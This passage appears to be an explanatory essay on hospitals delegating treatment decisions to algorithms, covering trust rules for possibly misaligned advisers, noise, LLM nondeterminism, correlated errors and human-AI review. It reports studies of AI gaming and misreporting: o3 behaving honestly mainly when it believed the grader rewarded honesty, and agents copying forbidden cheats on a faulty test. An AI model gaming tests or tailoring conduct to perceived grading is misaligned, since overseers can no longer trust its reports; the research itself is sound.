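The oldest group comes last because the hospital can't protect it well. Only one in ten of these patients would benefit, so even under the strictest limit, a misaligned program could choose patients of whom nine in ten would be harmed. Among the youngest, the limit can be as high as 4/9, at which point a misaligned program does little more damage than choosing at random. An aligned program could also help the youngest group more, because treating everyone and treating no one would both be wrong for many of them.

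If the hospital scored harm at −3, its threshold for treating would rise to three quarters. The order would then depend on how far each group was from that threshold, adjusted for how far its patients' chances could move. The rule is fairly easy to apply because the hospital needs only the average result in each group.

### Taking advice up to a point

A doctor who makes the final decision can also limit how far the program's advice sways her. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser who reports a probability to a decision-maker, who may also have information of her own. The adviser is truthful with a known probability and may otherwise report anything. The decision-maker wants the rule with the highest expected payoff when a misaligned adviser does as much damage as it can.

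The best rule provably always has a "trust region". If the probability the adviser reports is inside the region, the decision-maker takes it at face value and combines it with whatever else she knows. If it is outside, she acts as though the adviser had reported a value on the region's edge. When the question has only two possible answers, such as whether a tumor is malignant, the region is an interval around her initial probability.

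Suppose a doctor starts at 50 percent and has no other information. An honest adviser's estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, and her loss is the square of the gap between her estimate and the truth. Dworczak and Smolin's formula for symmetric cases like this one gives the following regions:

| Probability that the adviser is aligned | Reports taken at face value |
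|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

A doctor who is 90 percent sure that her adviser is honest should treat its report of 97 percent as though it were 76 percent. The discount is this large because an honest adviser seldom gives extreme reports, while a misaligned one gives them whenever they would mislead her most. The drawback is that most of the extreme reports she discounts will be true.

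The hospital's choice is simpler because it can only treat or not treat. Dworczak and Smolin show that someone with two options and no information of her own should almost always trust the adviser completely or not at all. The threshold between the two depends on how much treating everyone would gain from the patients who benefit and how much it would lose on the others. It equals the larger amount divided by the sum of both. If 4/9 of patients benefit and the adviser is perfectly informed, the threshold is 5/9, the same as in the invented case. Partial trust makes sense for a decision with many gradations, such as a dose. For a yes-or-no decision, the hospital has to restrict the program's information or its treatment rate instead.

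With two possible answers, an adviser who is no more than 50 percent likely to be aligned is useless under this worst-case rule. With more answers, the requirement can be much lower. Suppose a patient has one of ten diseases and the adviser knows which. To make its reports worthless, a misaligned adviser has to ensure that each disease is named equally often whatever the patient has. If the adviser is 20 percent likely to be aligned, "gout" comes up at least 20 percent of the time among patients with gout, so it would have to come up at least that often among all other patients too. The same is true of the other nine names, but ten names can't each come up 20 percent of the time. The same argument applies to any probability of alignment above 10 percent, so above that level the reports have some value. How much depends on the decision, and someone who only has to choose whether to treat the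 patient may still gain nothing.

Dworczak and Smolin recommend fixing the rule in advance, so that nobody has to decide in each case how far to trust the program. In radiology, for instance, a doctor would treat a near-certain prediction as strong evidence, but would need a further test or a second opinion before acting as though it were conclusive. The rule depends on the probability that the program is aligned, and the experiments on o3 suggest that this would be hard to estimate.

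### One task or every task

Most people a hospital delegates to share some of its goals but not all of them. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and see doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. They do so because the adviser or doctor knows more than they do. The paper weighs a delegate's misalignment against its accuracy and its "reach", the range of problems it can take on.

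In one of its examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. Opening earns her 2 on average, so she always opens. Bob can first look in another box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him choose would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob gets either 4 more than Alice or 3 less whenever he opens the box, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a bad box or leaves a good one. With Bob choosing, Alice earns only 1.92. His knowledge is worth 0.33 to her and his misalignment costs her 0.42, so she should choose for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict by a wider margin, because their total for Bob leaves out two of his winning cases.)

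Greater reach, meaning more options to choose from, can reverse such a verdict. In another example, Bob has the same aims and knowledge as Alice but can choose from five kinds of box, while she can choose from three. Her boxes earn 0.67 on average and his earn 1.9, so even if he kept 1 for himself, she would do better with him because she would get 0.9. A hospital program has a similar advantage if it works through the night, when no doctor is free. But a program that sees more patients can also harm more of them.

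Herrmann and colleagues set a far higher standard for a delegate who may decide anything. They prove, under some technical conditions, that it is rational to hand over every possible decision only if, on learning what the delegate believes and wants, one would agree with how it ranks any two options. The idea behind the proof is that if the hospital and the program would rank two options differently, the choice between them is one of the decisions the hospital has handed over, and the program will choose wrongly.

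Suppose the program gives a little too much weight to avoiding lawsuits. It will withhold a drug from some patients the hospital would want to have it, so the hospital shouldn't let it decide everything. The hospital could still let the program calculate doses, where concern about lawsuits hardly affects the answer. It could even let the program choose which patients get the drug, if the benefit of its better reading of charts outweighs the harm from the treatments it wrongly withholds. To judge this, the hospital has to forecast which decisions will come up, and the forecast may be wrong if a more capable program starts to meet situations that the doctors never faced.

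The proof assumes that both sides have consistent preferences and act on them. Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks often don't, but they expect real systems to be harder to trust with everything than the agents in the proof.

### Is a fully hostile program a fair assumption?

A program that identifies exactly which patients a drug will harm, and then gives it to them, sounds more like sabotage than an ordinary fault. Fudenberg and Liang reply that misalignment doesn't require malice or deception, only that the program's effective goal differs from the hospital's, for example because its developers trained it on something easier to measure. They are right, but such a program would seldom do the worst thing possible. In the 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang say that they study the two extremes to get clean results, and in the 2026 version they leave partial alignment to future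 work.

Dworczak and Smolin have a better reply. Misalignment can take many forms, and a rule designed for the worst of them gives a guarantee that holds for all the others. The price is that the hospital may turn down a program that would have done well under any likely fault. The invented case shows how high the price can be. With 4/9 of patients benefiting and a perfectly informed adviser when aligned, the required q depends on what the misaligned adviser would do:

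| What a misaligned adviser would do | Its result per patient | q needed to beat treating nobody | q needed to beat doctors who earn 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat exactly those whom the drug harms | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Treat everyone | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | Above 0 | 0.45 |

A program that had learned to increase a drug company's sales might treat everyone, and one that had learned to avoid lawsuits might treat nobody. If the hospital can say which wrong goals are plausible, it should use that knowledge, and it can often accept a program that the worst-case rule would reject. If it can't, planning for the first row is the safe choice. The late version of o3 doesn't fit any row very well. It kept its promise in 91 percent of attempts when the grader seemed to reward honesty, so its behavior could be nearly ideal until someone changed what it thought the grader rewarded.

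Economists applied this analysis to people before they applied it to algorithms. Fudenberg and Liang took the idea of a treatment rate partly from Alexander Frankel's work on hiring managers, in which the employer caps the share of applicants a manager may accept. Regulators in the United States already look at hiring and loan-denial rates by group when they decide which employers and banks to investigate. A hospital could cap how often its doctors prescribe a drug, or hide patients' insurance status from them.

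Doctors are less dangerous than an all-knowing adviser partly because they know less. In the invented case, doctors who earn 0.2 are right about roughly 76 percent of patients. If they used that skill against the hospital, it would lose 0.31 per patient, compared with 0.56 if the perfect adviser did the same. If the hospital is only 95 percent sure that its doctors are aligned, their expected result falls from 0.2 to about 0.17, and the q that the adviser needs falls from 0.76 to 0.73. Doubting the doctors as well as the program therefore changes the comparison only a little, unless the hospital has serious reason to suspect them.

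The hospital also tends to doubt only a few of its doctors. If one doctor in twenty is pursuing the wrong goal, the other nineteen are still treating their patients properly, whereas a one-in-twenty chance that a program is pursuing the wrong goal is a chance that it is doing so with every patient.

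## What does reproducibility add, and what does it cost?

Because doctors differ, they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But their differences also mean that a patient's treatment may depend on which doctor she sees. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" and measure it with "noise audits".

Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account of an audit at an insurance company. Fifty underwriters, who set premiums, read the same realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and each named a price. For each pair of underwriters, Kahneman divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. The median result was 55 percent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by that much. Claims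 adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43 percent. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent.

Other professions have similar problems. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical examination for doctors, where differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

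### Bias and noise

Suppose the right answer to a question is t, and a decision-maker's answers X vary around an average of m. The average squared error then has two parts:

average of (X − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (X − m)²

The first part is the square of the bias, and the second is the noise. There is no third part because answers above and below m cancel out.

If the right dose for a patient is 5 milligrams, and the hospital's doctors would give her 5.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, their average squared error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. An algorithm that always gives 6 milligrams has twice the bias but no noise, so its squared error is 1. If it always gave 6.5, its squared error would be 2.25, and the doctors would be more accurate despite their noise.

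In a yes-or-no decision, noise can even help. It reduces the harm from a bad rule, though it also reduces the benefit of a good one. Suppose 60 percent of a group would benefit from the blood thinner. Under the hospital's scoring, always treating gains 0.2 per patient, while treating a random 70 percent of the group gains 0.14. If 40 percent would benefit, always treating loses 0.2 per patient and treating a random 70 percent loses 0.14.

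People's mistakes aren't purely random, either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered everyday reasoning questions and were later asked again the ones they had missed. Their accuracy on the two attempts correlated at 0.60, so inattention and guessing can't explain all of their mistakes.

### What a repeatable decision allows

Suppose a woman complains that the algorithm refused her mother the drug. An engineer runs the program again on the same chart and gets the same refusal. The engineer then changes one entry at a time, and the decision switches to "treat" when she converts a blood test back to the laboratory's old units. Now that she knows the cause, she can correct the program for all later patients, run it again on every chart since the units changed, and give the hospital a list of patients whose decisions change.

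To rerun a past decision, the hospital must keep each chart as it stood on the day, and the vendor must keep the exact version of the program. A cryptographic proof can confirm that it was the version used. If the engineer changes only a patient's recorded sex and leaves a pregnancy on the chart, she may wrongly conclude that sex makes no difference. The test also shows only what the program would have decided, so she can't use it to learn how the patient would have fared.

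Researchers can use the same method on a large scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its hiring models, to see what would have happened if each person had applied everywhere. Nobody could ask human recruiters at hundreds of firms to assess all 939 people. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of the models.

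*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that gave oral examinations to 247 programming students with no staff in the room. Students filed 23 appeals, which teaching assistants decided by reading the transcript and the student's code. Thirteen of the appeals were traced to one recurring error, which the staff corrected for every affected student. The transcripts were at least as important to this correction as the program's consistency. A human examiner could keep transcripts too, but their mistakes might not have had a common cause to correct.

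A doctor can't repeat a decision in this way. Even if she has forgotten the patient, she may be less tired than before or have learned something since. The hospital could show her the old chart with the name removed, and according to an interview in McKinsey Quarterly, people do give different answers to the same problem when they don't recognize it. But if her answer changes, the hospital can't tell whether the cause was her mood, her new knowledge or the missing name. Such tests are still worth doing because they show how noisy her judgment is, even if they can't explain a particular decision.

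### Why a program may not repeat itself

A fixed risk formula gives the same chart the same score every time, but language models often give different answers to the same prompt. For each token of text, a language model calculates a probability for every possible choice, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called "temperature" controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer should be the same each time.

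In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a model 1,000 times at that setting. He got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

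The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. The same chart can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet hours. These differences usually don't change the output. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

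To fix this, He rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes work on the same problem in SGLang, a popular program for running language models. A different chip or software version can still change the results, so a hospital that wants to replay old decisions should keep those fixed too.

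A program that always gives the same answer to the same chart may still change its answer when somebody rewords the chart. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates add up under such a rule, so a program that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time.

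These figures don't apply directly to hospital charts. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception. But the hospital can copy the method by testing its algorithm on charts that differ only in wording or layout. If the algorithm fails, fixing the order of addition would not help.

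### When errors occur together

If a decision-maker is wrong in a share p of n cases, the expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are related. The variance does depend on how they are related. If the errors in any two cases have a correlation of ρ,

variance of the number of errors = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and only n × p × (1 − p) is left. The rest comes from the pairs of cases, and there are so many pairs that even a weak correlation matters. For 1,000 patients and an error rate of 5 percent, the expected number of errors is always 50, but the spread changes greatly:

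| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 69 |
| 1 | 218 |

An algorithm could have a correlation of 0.1 between its errors if it made about 34 errors per 1,000 patients in nineteen years out of twenty and about 350 in the other year, after a change such as a laboratory switching units. Doctors whose errors were independent would make between 36 and 64 per 1,000 patients in almost every year.

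A hospital that cares only about expected loss has no reason to prefer one pattern to the other unless 350 errors in one year are more than seven times as bad as 50, for instance because a wave of bleeding patients would use up its beds and blood supplies. Correlation also makes a track record less informative, because the whole record may come from a good year. For estimating the long-run error rate, 1,000 patients with a correlation of 0.1 provide only about as much information as ten independent ones.

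### One program in many institutions

If one hospital wrongly refuses a patient, she can usually ask another. But if both hospitals use the same program and the same records, the second will refuse her too.

Bommasani and colleagues found something similar in hiring. Their data covered about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 percent got a negative recommendation for all ten. Pymetrics recommended against 42 percent of applications on average, and at that rate only about one person in 6,000 would fail ten independent assessments. Some jobs are harder to get than others, so the researchers used each job's own rejection rate to calculate how many people would fail everywhere by chance. More people still failed everywhere than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications. Their comparison follows *Picking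 on the Same Person* (2022), which divides the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate expected by chance. In an earlier study of 108 large American firms that did not share a single screening system, the two rates were about equal.

Pymetrics also reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect someone's later applications. But the data don't show that the people who failed everywhere were good candidates. Some may have been a poor fit for all ten jobs, in which case the recommendations were both consistent and correct.

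Buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when made by different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and used it to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants at random.

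Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excessive. Two models may fail together because a question is hard. When they allowed for difficulty, the apparent correlation shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjusted correlation will not reveal it.

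Two programs that read the same chart would both miss the woman's hidden ulcer whichever explanation is right, but a hospital looking for a remedy needs to know which one is. If the programs fail because they are alike, a different sort of program may help, but if the chart lacks the answer, somebody has to examine the patient.

Sharing an algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that both share. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm hires that ranking's next choice, so the same errors affect both hires. A separate ranking may identify a better candidate among those who remain. They prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm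 whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither used it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the possible loss is limited and describes this as reassuring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give the general bound as a factor of two, so the firms could lose at most half of the achievable value, though the loss is usually much smaller. This kind of loss matters little for the blood thinner, because patients don't compete for it as firms compete for candidates. The lost second opinion is the bigger problem there.

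### Errors that spread between programs

Programs that read one another's work can also pick up bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

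Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

The cheating did not always spread. One of the six commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

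All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so medical mistakes may not spread in this way. But the results show that testing one agent alone can be misleading. If copies of the hospital's program can read each other's notes on earlier patients, the hospital should include those notes in its tests, because they can affect the program's decisions.

### Are shared errors easier to fix?

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics of shared algorithms exaggerate. Human errors are correlated too. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without one but not how many people do. That argument doesn't apply to blood thinners, since the number of patients who get one isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove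 when every outcome depends on one algorithm.

How much this helps depends on how quickly someone finds the fault. Suppose a fault causes one wrong decision a week at each hospital it affects. If only one hospital's doctors have the fault, it causes one wrong decision a week, but if fifty hospitals use a program with the fault, it causes fifty. The program does as much damage in about ten weeks as the doctors at one hospital would in ten years, so someone has to find the fault fifty times as fast to keep the total damage the same. Each hospital still sees only one wrong decision a week, so the pattern may go unnoticed unless the hospitals pool their records. However, if the doctors at every hospital have comparable faults of their own, the weekly damage is the same and the program is much easier to repair, because one correction fixes it at all fifty hospitals.

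When everyone decides alike, it is also harder to notice that another decision would have been better. Hedden and Raghavan consider this the most compelling objection. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one with the better results so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people who share all their information may abandon it together and never find out that it was better. Separate groups that didn't share information were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better option. Similarly, if every hospital's program withholds the drug from a certain kind of patient, no one can learn from the records that such patients would have benefited. Hospitals that share a program can avoid this by having it sometimes choose the less promising option, or by sending some patients to a different decision-maker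 at random, as Manski recommends.

Agreement is good evidence only when the parties could have disagreed. Suppose two doctors are each right 80 percent of the time about whether to treat, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the doctors agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 percent. A program with the same accuracy and fixed settings gives the same answer every time, so the chance that it is right stays at 80 percent however often it is run. Agreement between different programs can add almost as little if they tend to make the same errors. Sunstein, as Conversable Economist reports, describes a contest in which 160 teams used data on thousands of families to predict how the children's lives would turn out. The organizers concluded that the entries were "much better at predicting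 each other than at predicting the truth".

If a hospital repeats a case and gets two different answers, at least one of them is a mistake, and the hospital learns this without waiting for the patient's outcome. If the answers match, the hospital learns only that the decision-maker is consistent.

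## Is it safer to combine the two than to choose one?

Because doctors and algorithms make different mistakes, a hospital might have a doctor review an algorithm's recommendations, hoping to correct mistakes that either would make alone. This works only if the two go wrong on different patients and somebody can tell which of them is right about a particular patient.

Suppose the algorithm makes the right decision for 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor may overturn any decision. She corrects 40 of its 100 mistakes, which sounds like valuable protection. But she also overturns 5 percent of the right decisions, or 45, so the hospital makes five more mistakes than it would without her. If the algorithm is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong decisions and a share s of its right ones, she changes the share of right decisions by

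e × c − (1 − e) × s

When the algorithm's error rate e is 10 percent, a reviewer helps only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If a better algorithm cuts e to 1 percent, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. If she reads the same chart as the algorithm and it omits the patient's ulcer, her chance c of correcting a mistake caused by that omission is close to zero. The formula counts all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who prevents a few deaths may be worth having even if she introduces 45 minor errors.

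### How combinations compare with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

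In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team had used the same AI accuracy and the same interface for different tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
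|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the human's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 88 percent on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds. People could have gained a lot on the reviews, but they couldn't tell when to trust themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, the hospital's doctors would be worse at catching the algorithm's errors on tasks they are weak at, which is where the hospital most wants an algorithm.

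Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation across studies. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. The main finding is more credible because it agrees with the 2024 result.

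Both analyses compare the combination with the better performer, which assumes that someone knows whether the human or the algorithm is better. A hospital that doesn't know might reasonably prefer a combination that is seldom the worst option, even if it is never the best.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much combining human and AI answers could improve accuracy. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the majority human answer 49.9 percent. The human majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so a method that always picked the right side when they disagreed would have reached about 78 percent.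 The best rule based on each side's confidence reached 69.3 percent, a gain over the model alone too small to distinguish from chance. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

The team also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong. People mostly adopted the model's good answers and seldom caught its bad ones. None of the participants were specialists, and a cardiologist reviewing prescriptions might do better.

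### Trials with doctors

Wrong suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The drop might be smaller with a real product whose failures the radiologists had seen.

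In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* used the same cases to test a better way of working together. The doctor and a program built on GPT-4 each analyzed the case, and the program then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. The 70 doctors scored 75 percent with their usual resources, 82 percent when the program gave a second opinion and 85 percent when it went first. The program alone scored 87 percent, not significantly more than the 85 percent. With the new design, doctors gained most of the benefit that those in the earlier trial had missed, but they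 still did not measurably improve on the program's own score.

Everett and colleagues also found that when the doctor went first, the program's supposedly independent list included all three of her initial diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when the program went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should run the program before entering the doctor's diagnoses.

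With real patients, the gains have been harder to find. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The model may therefore have a modest benefit, but the trial doesn't establish one.

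The model's advice may not have been the main problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and considered 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought that clinicians were justified in following or ignoring the advice in only 28 percent of cases. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that the experts didn't know about, but the other 72 percent is a large share to explain that way.

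The most successful example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, in which the AI and the radiologists did different jobs. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the AI scored each mammogram's risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for almost 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

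This is good evidence that the combination beats radiologists alone. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes a JAMA article warning that physician supervision may sometimes make AI less accurate. Medical Economics reports a stronger claim, that adding a physician tends to worsen outcomes once AI alone is reliably better. The pooled experiments support that as an average, but the hospital needs to know its own doctors' c and s.

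### Laws that require a human reviewer

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that the reviewer is capable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rely on abilities that people have not shown.

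An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. When people do use discretion, they tend to use it badly. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In the Dane County bail experiment, seeing the formula's recommendation didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. The laws don't define "meaningful" review. The usual suggestions for achieving it are explanations and training. Explanations can increase trust in wrong answers unless they let someone check the answers, and training reduces overreliance but doesn't remove it.

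Green thinks the problem is the task of reviewing an algorithm. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. The promise of review also makes a bad algorithm look acceptable and lets its owners blame the reviewers for its mistakes. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

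Green mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better-designed reviews might work. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why it wants it, with evidence that the planned review works, and then get public approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. The hospital could collect such evidence by mixing test charts with known errors into the doctors' queue, then counting how many right and wrong decisions the doctors overturn.

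### Letting the algorithm decide within limits

A doctor who reviews every decision has many chances to overturn a right one. The hospital could instead have its doctors set limits in advance and let the algorithm decide freely within them. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyze this arrangement for decisions that are numbers, such as a price or a dose. If the algorithm's number falls outside the range, the nearest limit replaces it. The effect on the average loss depends only on the cases where that happens:

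reduction in expected loss = average of [loss from the algorithm's number − loss from the nearest limit], counting 0 when the number is inside the range

Limiting a number to a range can do harm only if the range sometimes leaves out the right answer. If the range always contains the right answer, moving an outside number to the nearest limit brings it closer to the right answer.

Suppose most patients need 5 milligrams of a drug, doctors cap the algorithm's dose at 8, and the loss is the square of the error in milligrams. For some of these patients, a misread blood test leads the algorithm to prescribe 15 milligrams. The cap reduces the loss for each of them by 91, from 100 to 9. A few unusual patients need 10 milligrams, and the algorithm correctly prescribes 10. The cap raises the loss for each of them from 0 to 4. If 1,000 patients include 50 with misread tests and 20 unusual ones, the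 cap prevents a loss of 4,550 and adds a loss of 80. If they include one with a misread test and 30 unusual ones, it prevents 91 and adds 120, so the hospital would be better off without the cap.

A limit also becomes less useful as the algorithm improves. Suppose the algorithm estimates a standard dose by averaging the right doses of past patients, and those doses have a standard deviation of 2 milligrams. The doctors' upper limit is 0.1 milligrams too low. With 100 past patients, the estimate is typically off by 0.2 milligrams, and the limit reduces the expected loss. With 10,000, the estimate is typically off by 0.02 milligrams, and the same limit increases it. Chen, Hu and Li conclude that when an algorithm approaches the best decision as its data grow, limits that don't improve with the data usually don't help.

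They describe three situations in which more data won't fix the algorithm but limits can still help. The algorithm may lack an important fact, as when a gas station's pricing software has no data on prices at the station around the corner. It may assume the wrong kind of relationship, such as a straight line when the true relationship is a curve. Or its data may be contaminated, as the hospital's are when the laboratory changes its units.

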